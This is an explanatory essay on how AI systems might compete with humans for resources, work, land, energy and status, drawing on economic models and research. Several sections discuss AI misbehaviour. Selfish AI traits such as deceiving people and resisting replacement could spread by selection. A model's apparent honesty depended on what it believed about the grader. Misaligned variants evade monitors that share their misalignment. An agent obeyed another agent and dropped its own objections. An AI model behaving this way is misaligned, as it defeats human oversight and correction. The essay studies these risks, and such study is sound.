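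In four worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents carry on as before even if they had no energy. Gifts of energy fell to 1, from 41 in comparable worlds. But although the agents no longer needed work to survive, they still held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises about who would get which task. Perhaps they competed for tasks because training had taught them to complete tasks, and they could not complete one without being given it.

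This seems to be good evidence that AI agents can start competing economically and politically without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that they have a drive to accumulate. In the main experiment, the agents lasted an average of only 11 of the 25 days and used energy equal to more than half their starting supply on their own thinking. They may also have been partly imitating people, since they had learned from human writing, which is full of loans, elections and broken promises. The experiment also had them competing with other agents rather than with humans.

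### Whether natural selection would favour selfish AI

Competition could also arise from the way AI systems spread, even if developers rarely trained a greedy one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems inherit many features from old ones, because developers copy code, reuse models and train new models on the output of earlier ones.
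3. Some systems spread more than others, because firms, armies and customers prefer them.
4. Whatever features help a system to spread will therefore become more common.
5. In a competitive world these features are likely to include selfish ones, such as deceiving people, gathering resources and resisting replacement.

"Selfish" has its biological meaning here. A cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest is selfish whether or not it understands what it is doing. Two AI bookkeepers might do equally good work, but one keeps its records in a standard format, while the other happens to use a format that no other program can read. Firms using the first can easily switch to a competitor, and some do, but firms using the second find switching too much trouble. After a few years the second bookkeeper is far more common, although nobody asked for a program that was hard to replace.

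The first four steps are hard to dispute, and they don't require AI systems to have genes or offspring. But the traits that selection produces depend on who or what does the selecting. The four steps are equally true of cattle, which vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, and people have bred them to be docile.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild, because people with foresight choose which systems to build and keep, and can choose them for obedience and lack of aggression. Such selection can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, allowing only the tamest in each generation to reproduce. Within about ten generations, some cubs were wagging their tails at people.

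AI developers have had some success of the same kind. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added realistic scenarios to a model's training that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, although these scenarios made up only a small share of the training. The model also improved on subjects that the scenarios had not covered, and it resisted users' attempts to manipulate it into misbehaving better than the original model did.

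But breeders can only select for traits they can see. Belyaev's foxes presumably couldn't work out that tame foxes were allowed to breed, and then fake tameness. The o3 results suggest that a model can do something similar, since the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A developer who keeps the models that look most honest may be keeping some that are merely good at recognising tests. Breeders also have their own interests. Farmers have bred chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and AI companies have to choose traits that sell.

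Boudry and Friederich concede that the danger would be grave if AI systems went "feral" and multiplied without human supervision. So their disagreement with Hendrycks is largely about how much control developers will keep over which systems spread. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to gradually reduce that control, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect it to reduce human oversight inside firms.

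### Which traits spread during training

Selection also takes place within a single training run, where researchers can measure it. On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework as a way to quantify the pressures that make a trait more or less common, in a debate that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

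A closely related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form the equation is:

change in the average level of a trait = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

The covariance is positive if individuals with the trait tend to succeed more than those without it. In evolution, success means having offspring, while in training it means how strongly an attempt is reinforced.

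Suppose a model speculates about the grader in half of its attempts at a task, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. The covariance between speculation and success is then 0.05 and the average success rate is 0.5, so the share of attempts that include speculation rises by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 in one round, from 50% to 60%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 69% after two rounds and 98% after ten.

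The speculation need not have caused any of the successes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes an experiment in which a very simple artificial model earned rewards based only on the quality of its actions, while a separate trait tended to accompany either the good actions or the bad ones. The trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones. A developer could therefore train an unwanted trait into a model without ever rewarding it on purpose. But training can't reinforce a trait that never appears, so it helps a great deal if a model starts out without the worst ones.

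The variety of training tasks probably matters too. A trick for passing one type of coding test is reinforced only on that type, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore this and finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first. The December framework makes the same prediction for a fixed amount of training. This is a problem for developers, because they also need varied tasks to make models generally useful. But the same mathematics applies to good traits, so honesty would also spread if it were reliably rewarded across many kinds of task.

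### When misaligned variants would take over

Once AI systems are at work in the world, the people who want to keep them aligned have to make misalignment unprofitable. Mohseni works out how much this takes, as part of a larger model of bargaining between humans and AI. He assumes that variants of AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves some share of its resources to humans, while a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors sometimes catch a misaligned variant and take away a fraction of what it has. Misaligned variants then spread if

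chance of detection × fraction removed < share that aligned variants leave to humans

The left side is what a misaligned variant can expect to lose by being caught, and the right side is what an aligned variant gives up by leaving humans a share. Suppose that share is 0.2, and monitors remove half of what a misaligned variant has when they catch it.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variants |
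|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 | spread |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | hold level |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | die out |

With detection at 0.3, misaligned variants grow about 6% faster than aligned ones each round. If they started with 1% of the resources, they would have more than half after 76 rounds. Whether that is alarming depends on how long a round lasts, which could be a year for a business that reinvests its profits or a few hours for software that can rent computers and copy itself.

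Harsher penalties can make up for poor detection. If monitors took all of a misaligned variant's resources, as a developer does when it retires a model, they would need to catch only a little over a fifth of misaligned variants. Monitoring has to be stricter when aligned variants are more generous to humans, because a selfish variant could then gain more by not being generous. If aligned variants left humans half of everything, taking half of a misaligned variant's resources would only leave it even with the aligned ones, even if monitors caught it every time.

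Monitoring becomes more fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors never report anyone, so detection falls as misaligned variants become more common. A detection rate of 0.6 then works only while fewer than a third of the variants are misaligned, because at one third it has dropped to 0.4, the break-even point. If the share rises to 40%, detection falls to 0.36 and misaligned variants start to spread, which weakens the monitoring further. The model may be too optimistic in one respect, because in the Hugging Face incident an agent with sound objections dropped them when another agent told it to go ahead. But other agents there resisted the group, so an AI population might also police itself better than it does in the model.

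The condition describes a possible future more than the present. Models spread today because developers train them and customers pay for them, so a model that secretly kept money for itself would gain few extra copies by doing so. That would change if AI systems could buy their own computing power. It could also change without any AI system disobeying, if owners used the profits from their agents to run more of them. An agent that left less for workers, customers and neighbours would then earn more for its owner, who would have a strong reason to copy it. The owner would not punish it for this, so any penalty would have to come from courts, regulators or customers.

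## Competition for work, land and energy

AI could make people poorer by doing their work for less, which would lower their wages, or by giving land and electricity more profitable uses, which would raise their bills. Someone whose pay halves is still better off if everything they buy costs a quarter as much, so the effect on living standards depends on how pay changes relative to prices.

### Keeping a job that AI does better

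The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every one of them. He relies on the principle of comparative advantage, which says that each worker should do the job for which they give up the least value in other work.

Suppose an hour of computing time is worth $1,000 if an AI doctor uses it to see patients and $2,000 if an AI engineer uses it to design circuits. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour and can't design circuits. If the AI sees the patients, the hour yields $1,000 and the doctor has nothing to do. If the doctor sees the patients and the AI designs circuits, the hour yields $2,200. The doctor keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much per hour as the AI would, because the computing time is worth more when it is used to design circuits.

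In the same example, the doctor can charge at most $400 an hour. The AI could do an hour of the doctor's work in twelve minutes, which would earn $400 if spent on circuit design, so a clinic would switch to AI if the doctor charged more. Now suppose that data centres multiply until the best engineering projects are all under way, and one more hour of computing time earns only $500. Twelve minutes are then worth $100, so the doctor can charge at most $100 an hour.

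Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which increases the demand for AI and keeps raising the value of its time. That is probably true of the total value of AI's work. But the doctor's pay depends on the value of one more hour of computing, which need not rise if the supply of hardware grows as fast as demand.

### The ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this leads if AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In the long run, he finds:

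highest wage for a job = computing power needed to do the job × value of a unit of computing power

The value of a unit levels off, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing with its stock of computers. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, although wages do not.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people keep some essential work. If AI ran all the factories and people ran all the power stations, the factories could double in number every few years but the people could not, so a shortage of electricity would soon hold back everything else. The owners of the computers would then gain more by using some of them to run power stations. Restrepo expects people to keep only work that growth does not depend on, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and live performance. Even in those jobs, they could not earn more than the cost of the computing needed to replace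 them.

It is hard to say how soon the ceiling would matter. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which would make the computers equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, the world's computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that the computing power that goes into leading AI models doubles every six months. At that pace the growth would take 8 to 12 years, but the world's total computing power grows more slowly. However, an AI system may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

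Restrepo also finds, more optimistically, that total wages in a competitive market should never fall below their level before AI, although some workers could still lose. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as before, they would produce as much as they used to. If wages outside were lower than that, the economy could produce more by sending people to the zone. But the argument fails if the zone needs other scarce things, such as land, because the workers there would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

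The transition could be smooth or very rough, depending on what holds AI back. If it is a shortage of computers, firms automate each job gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If it is a missing technique, every firm can adopt the technique as soon as someone finds it, and pay drops suddenly for workers whose last unautomated task it covers.

### Why wages could fall before full automation

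*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as many small tasks, ordered by how much computing each one takes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task humans can.) Producing anything requires all the tasks. Machines can do only the ones that need less computing, but they can do more of them as computers improve.

Korinek and Suh's simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour. If machines and workers were spread evenly over all tasks, machines would cover 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82%, of them. As long as AI can do fewer than 82% of tasks, people are scarce in the remainder and earn much more than machines do. Once AI can do more than 82%, the remaining tasks no longer occupy everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's wage to what a machine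 earns. With these starting values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 at first to 0.5 after the collapse, even though AI still can't do up to 18% of tasks.

Investment can prevent this. If the stock of machinery doubles, the threshold moves from 82% to 90%. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast new machines are built, and Korinek and Suh simulated several scenarios.

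| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
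| Business as usual with a fixed input | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Peak after about 10 years and fall to a machine's earnings by year 25 |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because automation is slow and people always have tasks that AI cannot do. The only change is that production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which accounts for a tenth of income. This shortage discourages investment in new machines, so automation eventually outpaces the growth in machines.

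Wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, while Restrepo finds that total wages never fall below their old level, because Korinek and Suh's workers start out with machinery that makes them more productive. Once AI creates better uses for the machinery, a zone without AI would have to pay much more to rent it. Without any machinery, its workers would produce exactly the 0.5 that they earn after the collapse. Korinek and Suh's assumption is closer to real life, since few people today could produce much with their bare hands.

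*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a more optimistic model, in which labour income can survive even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, if AI makes people productive enough at the remaining tasks or investment is fast enough. Either effect would have to be very large to make up for people losing nearly all their work.

### Horses

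The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things throughout, but their numbers fell because the work no longer covered the cost of their upkeep. Smith points out that food was getting cheaper, but keeping horses also required city land for stables and people's time, both of which had become more useful for other things. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes more generally that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

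Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people can own property and vote. A family with a house and some shares can get by on much lower wages, and can vote for a government that taxes the owners of AI. People can also learn new trades, which helps as long as there are trades that AI does not do more cheaply. The comparison with horses fits best for people who rent their homes, have no savings and live in countries with little public support, and most of the world's people are closer to that position than to owning a house and shares.

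One commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI could do everything a person does with fewer physical resources, it would be more productive to use those resources for more AI than to keep people alive. No government that answers to voters would accept this, but a market might partly bring it about by raising the price of what people need.

### Who gets the land and the power

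Smith accepts that this could happen. People don't need computer chips to live, so AI can use any number of chips without hurting them, but they do need energy and land. If chips became so easy to make that energy was the only limit on AI, its owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. As precedents, Smith mentions that farming businesses take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

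He thinks an extreme outcome is unlikely, partly because chips are very hard to make. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay two years later, he put more weight on the danger and called for some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres can use.

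Cheap AI does not necessarily make land dearer, however. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with goods that AI makes cheaper and cheaper, a fixed supply of something like land, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or use to make the automated goods. People in the model spend a fixed amount on land for every unit of the basic resource they consume directly. It follows that:

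total land rent = that fixed amount × (total resources − resources used to make automated goods)

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, automated goods use 400 of them, and people spend as much on land as on direct consumption. Rents then total 600. AI then cuts the cost of automated goods by 90%. If people buy five times as many, those goods use only 200 units, and rents rise to 800. If they buy twelve and a half times as many, the goods use 500 units, and rents fall to 500. Cheaper food would probably raise rents, since people wouldn't eat five times as much, but cheaper computing might lower them.

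How a rise in rents affects people depends on what they own. In this example, the share of land a group uses is the average of its share of other spending power and its share of land ownership. If wage earners have 60% of the other spending power and own 40% of the land, they use half the land. If AI cuts their share of other spending power to 10%, they use a quarter. If they had owned no land, their share of land use would have fallen from 30% to 5%.

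Song's model leaves out AI companies' own demand for land and holds total resources constant, so it probably understates the pressure on land in a fast-growing economy. Korinek and Suh's model captures that pressure better because its fixed input is used in production, where machines need it as much as people do.

Computing hardware could become either scarce or plentiful. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of hardware such as computers and robots, because hardware would be the slowest-growing input that production needs. In Song's simulations, hardware owners keep earning a large income only if demand for computing keeps exceeding what the hardware can deliver. If demand levels off while AI gets more out of each chip, that income falls almost to zero.

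### What data centres have done so far

The clearest measured effect on electricity prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. In July 2024 the auction price jumped from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor later attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the auction's cost to data centres, including some that existed only in forecasts. Household bills in New Jersey rose roughly 17% to 20% the following June, largely because of the higher auction price.

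The effect varies from place to place. New customers also help to pay for power lines that a utility has to maintain anyway. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises than the rest. Data centres seem to raise bills mainly where they arrive faster than anyone can build power stations.

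Data centres use very little land. A campus that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, covers about 1,000 acres. The United States has nearly 900 million acres of farmland. Supplying the same campus with solar power would take 20,000 acres or more, so AI's demand for land may come mostly from its demand for energy. Data centres can still raise local land prices sharply. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them, developers have paid well over $1 million an acre, more than most house builders can afford.

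David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects serious scarcity to come late. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, he said that AI would probably be very good for the average person at first, with almost all goods and services becoming cheaper and better, and that this could last a long time. But after enough doublings of the machine economy, some basic resource, perhaps land or power, would run short, and people would have to compete with machines for it. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land that could instead support millions of digital minds, in a society that has come to see the family as selfish.

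Duvenaud calls this one of the less certain parts of his argument, and the timing depends heavily on growth. He describes a machine economy that might be a thousand times the size of today's. Reaching that size would take about 42 years at 18% annual growth, the rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, and about 350 years at 2%. Even during the comfortable period, people who lost their wages early would need another income to buy the cheap goods. The PJM auction also suggests that local shortages can arrive decades before a global one.

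### What has happened to jobs and pay

AI has not caused mass unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026, using records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do or help with. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI.

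Young workers fared much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where they use it mainly as an aid.

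Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Remote work is a rival explanation. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found the AI effect on junior hiring largely disappears once they separate it from the effect of remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are nearly the same as the jobs people can do from home, and beginners may be harder to train remotely. However, the gap in the ADP data persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, and it grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after the move to working from home. AI is therefore probably part of the cause, though it is hard to say how large a part.

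French evidence is more about firms' plans than about results. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Among those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

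*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in jobs at all levels of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for workers under 30 and for those without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The weaker growth among young workers resembles the American pattern, but AI does not explain the weaker growth among less educated workers well, since it is best at office work. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those from less exposed ones.

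The labour share of American business output outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The decline began long before today's AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it largely to weaker trade unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, with automation as a more recent cause.

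Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, as long as total income grows faster than the share shrinks. That is roughly what is happening now in America, where output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower the labour share and still raise average wages, although it might increase inequality and cut pay in some sectors. This estimate is reasonable for the next step of automation, but less reassuring about the last steps, where Restrepo's ceiling and Korinek and Suh's threshold apply.

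### What could keep human work valuable

For two centuries, people have found new work as machines took over the old. Smith notes that nobody was a digital marketer or a dance therapist in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs are new combinations of old elements. Writing instructions for an AI system, a new job a few years ago, combined deciding what one wants, putting it into words, and reading and judging the result. An AI system that could do all the elements of human work could do any new job as soon as it appeared. The historical record is therefore good evidence that people will keep finding new work for as long as AI systems cannot do some of those elements. Physical work may be the last element they learn to do, and Growiec and colleagues suggest that a shortage of robots could benefit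 manual workers for a while at the expense of office workers.

People might also pay for work because a human does it. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing under full automation if society reserves enough work for people, such as that of priests and judges. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. They would not, but medicine is a hard case because patients mostly care about the result. In chess, fans still follow human tournaments even though programs have been stronger than the world champion for decades. It is unclear whether such work could employ billions of people, and whether enough customers could afford it.

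Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think that checking AI's work will be the scarce input. The cost of getting AI to do a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. If an AI agent can draft a thousand contracts overnight and a lawyer can review twenty a day, clients pay for the lawyer's approval. Catalini and colleagues expect pay for work that is easy to measure to fall towards the cost of computing, and pay to hold up for people who can judge results and take responsibility for them.

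This would explain why experienced workers have done better than beginners so far. But Catalini and colleagues also describe how relying on experienced people to check AI's work could undermine itself. Lawyers learn to judge contracts by drafting them, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of people who can check the AI's work. The experts' corrections also become training data for the systems that replace them. Firms may also skip the checking when someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake, or leave it to another AI system that misses the same errors.

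## Competition for status

Some people may keep their work because customers want a human to do it. The number who do depends on what people admire and whether they compare AI systems with humans. Esteem also matters for its own sake, since most people would hate to be thought useless even if they had a good income.

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how they compare with what others have, such as the best seats in a theatre or a degree from the most selective university. Status is the purest example because it is itself a position in a ranking.

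### Prestige, dominance and rank

In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two sources of status. Prestige is esteem that others give freely, usually to someone they want to learn from, as trainees do with a good surgeon. Dominance is deference won by threat, as when shopkeepers pay a gangster. AI systems have so far gained mostly prestige, since people ask for their help because it is useful and are free to stop.

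If a town ranks its ten singers, one who moves up from seventh to third gains four places and the four she passes lose one each, so the gains and losses cancel out. Lessons could make all ten sing better, but there would still be only one first place.

If an AI singer arrives and the town ranks it first, all ten people drop a place. If the town ranks it fifth, only the bottom six do. If people see it as a kind of record player and don't rank it, nobody drops, although the town may still hire it for weddings.

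Most people get their esteem locally, as the best cook in the family or the colleague who understands the tax rules, and it hardly matters to them that someone elsewhere is better. Unlike a talented newcomer to one town, an AI system can be available in every town at once. Once everyone's phone can answer tax questions, the colleague may still know the rules better than anyone else in the office, but fewer people have a reason to value that knowledge.

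### Chess, Go and mathematics

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The world champion is still a human, because the international federation lets only humans compete for the title. A player who consults a program during a game is cheating. But champions are no longer the highest authorities on chess. If a grandmaster and a leading program disagree about a move, nearly everyone, usually including the grandmaster, believes the program.

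Some players compare themselves with machines. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Most other professionals kept playing, and the quality of their moves improved after AlphaGo.

Mathematicians' status is less protected than that of chess players, whose world title is reserved for humans. Much of a mathematician's standing comes from proving something first. When an internal OpenAI model solved Navier-Stokes, everyone who had been working on the problem lost the chance to solve it first, whether or not they think of the model as a mathematician.

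Mathematicians can still earn esteem by choosing good problems and explaining the answers. William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, argued in 1994 that their real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that a proof nobody understands does not do this. But AI systems can also explain proofs. AI's big results in mathematics are so recent that there is little evidence yet on whether mathematicians have lost status.

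### What a human maker is worth

Researchers can measure how much people value a human maker by showing them identical work under different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, describes 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated a sample lower if they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. The average penalty was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried to reduce the penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably.

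An AI label can also affect how much people contribute themselves. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Some participants read that a human professional had written the slogans, and others that an AI system had. The AI label lowered the slogans' ratings, made the task feel slightly less meaningful, and made people 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own. The drop in contributions came mainly from the Dutch participants, and an earlier experiment with a different task found that an AI label increased effort, so this result needs repeating.

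A penalty of 6.2% is fairly small, and a publisher who could get stories for almost nothing might accept it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but saying so did not commit them to paying. The penalty may also fade. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, which pools dozens of earlier studies, reports that the size of the bias varies with age, which may reflect a generational shift.

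People can only prefer human work if they know which work is human. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures humans had made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, but others judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and many of them believed a human had made it. The participants had found the test on a blog, so they may not be typical, but the result suggests that AI-made work can win a lot of admiration by being mistaken for human work.

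Listeners show a similar mixture of dislike for AI music and failure to notice it. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to the streaming service at the peak in June 2026, about 90,000 a day. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported that they accounted for under 3% of listening that spring, and that most of those streams were fraudulent. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 60% wanted to keep fully AI-generated tracks out of the major charts that list human-made ones, in effect giving them a separate ranking, as in chess.

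But separate charts require someone to tell AI-generated tracks from human-made ones. In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the libraries of about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and found at least one fully AI-generated track in 57% of them. These people were not the survey respondents, and one track in a large library is easy to miss. Deezer also promotes its own labelling of AI music, so it has an interest in the finding.

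### Whether people's care for each other protects them

Sam Altman argued in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humans have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. The chess federation's rules and the experiments with labels give this some support. People follow a champion's career partly because she was once a nervous ten-year-old, a kind of history that no program has.

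Kulveit and colleagues point out that developers can build AI systems that offer limitless affection, patience and understanding, which most people can't get from others. AI can also provide mentoring, therapy and teaching on a scale that human professionals could not match. Some people already have AI romantic partners, and a growing number describe a chatbot as a close friend.

Both claims could be true, because Altman is describing whom people care about, and Kulveit and colleagues are describing what people want to receive. A widower may love his daughter far more than a chatbot and still spend his evenings with the chatbot because it is always available. His daughter would then get less of his time, even though he thinks no less of her. It is unclear how often this happens, since there is little good evidence on whether AI companions replace human company or fill hours that people would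 have spent alone.

Even if Altman is right about people's feelings, those feelings protect human incomes only while the people who have them also have money to spend. If owners of AI companies wanted human musicians, teachers and friends, some of their wealth would flow back to other people, but an AI system with no such feelings would have no reason to pay for them. Mohseni counts Altman's view among the hopes that humans will stay needed, and objects that being needed protects people only if what they supply is worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

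### When esteem becomes power

Status becomes power when it changes what other people do. Being admired for chess rarely does this, so it brings little power. An admired adviser gets attention, so people hear her view before other views. If they also trust her, they check less of what she tells them, and she can persuade them more easily. Eventually an organisation may give her authority over a decision, and anyone who disagrees then has to justify disagreeing.

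People sometimes give this kind of trust to machines more readily than to one another. In an experiment that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, about 200 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice and could then revise their guess. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. But the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Chen and colleagues note that people resist algorithms for tasks they see as subjective, and quickly abandon them after seeing them make mistakes. In the slogan experiment, participants trusted an AI author less than a human one.

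Guessing weights is very different from choosing a cancer treatment, and most of the classic experiments predate modern chatbots. Studies of real work give some hints. Nikolova and colleagues describe a study at a leading consulting firm, where consultants who blindly followed an AI tool on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. In an anecdote reported in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), a psychologist told a Missouri Senate committee that her eight-year-old daughter took two days to trust a chatbot over people she had known for years.

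What people say about AI may be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In the survey that Wendel describes, only 17% said they trust AI, but 49% used it at least once a week.

A popular AI system can have great influence even if each user defers to it only slightly. Suppose two million people vote in an election, and half of them consult the same assistant. If its answers move 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, 10,000 votes change sides and the margin shifts by 20,000. The influence of a thousand human advisers with different opinions would partly cancel out. The company behind the assistant might have planned the shift, or training might have produced it by accident.

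### Legal standing

The law also grants status. A legal person can hold rights and duties, and lawyers distinguish natural persons, meaning humans, from juristic persons, such as companies. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of juristic persons to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, who held that a monastery could have rights, but not the same kind as a human, because it lacked a soul.

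AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, and some states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho passed a ban on AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since done the same, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026. A Missouri bill would also bar AI from owning property, being a spouse or managing a company.

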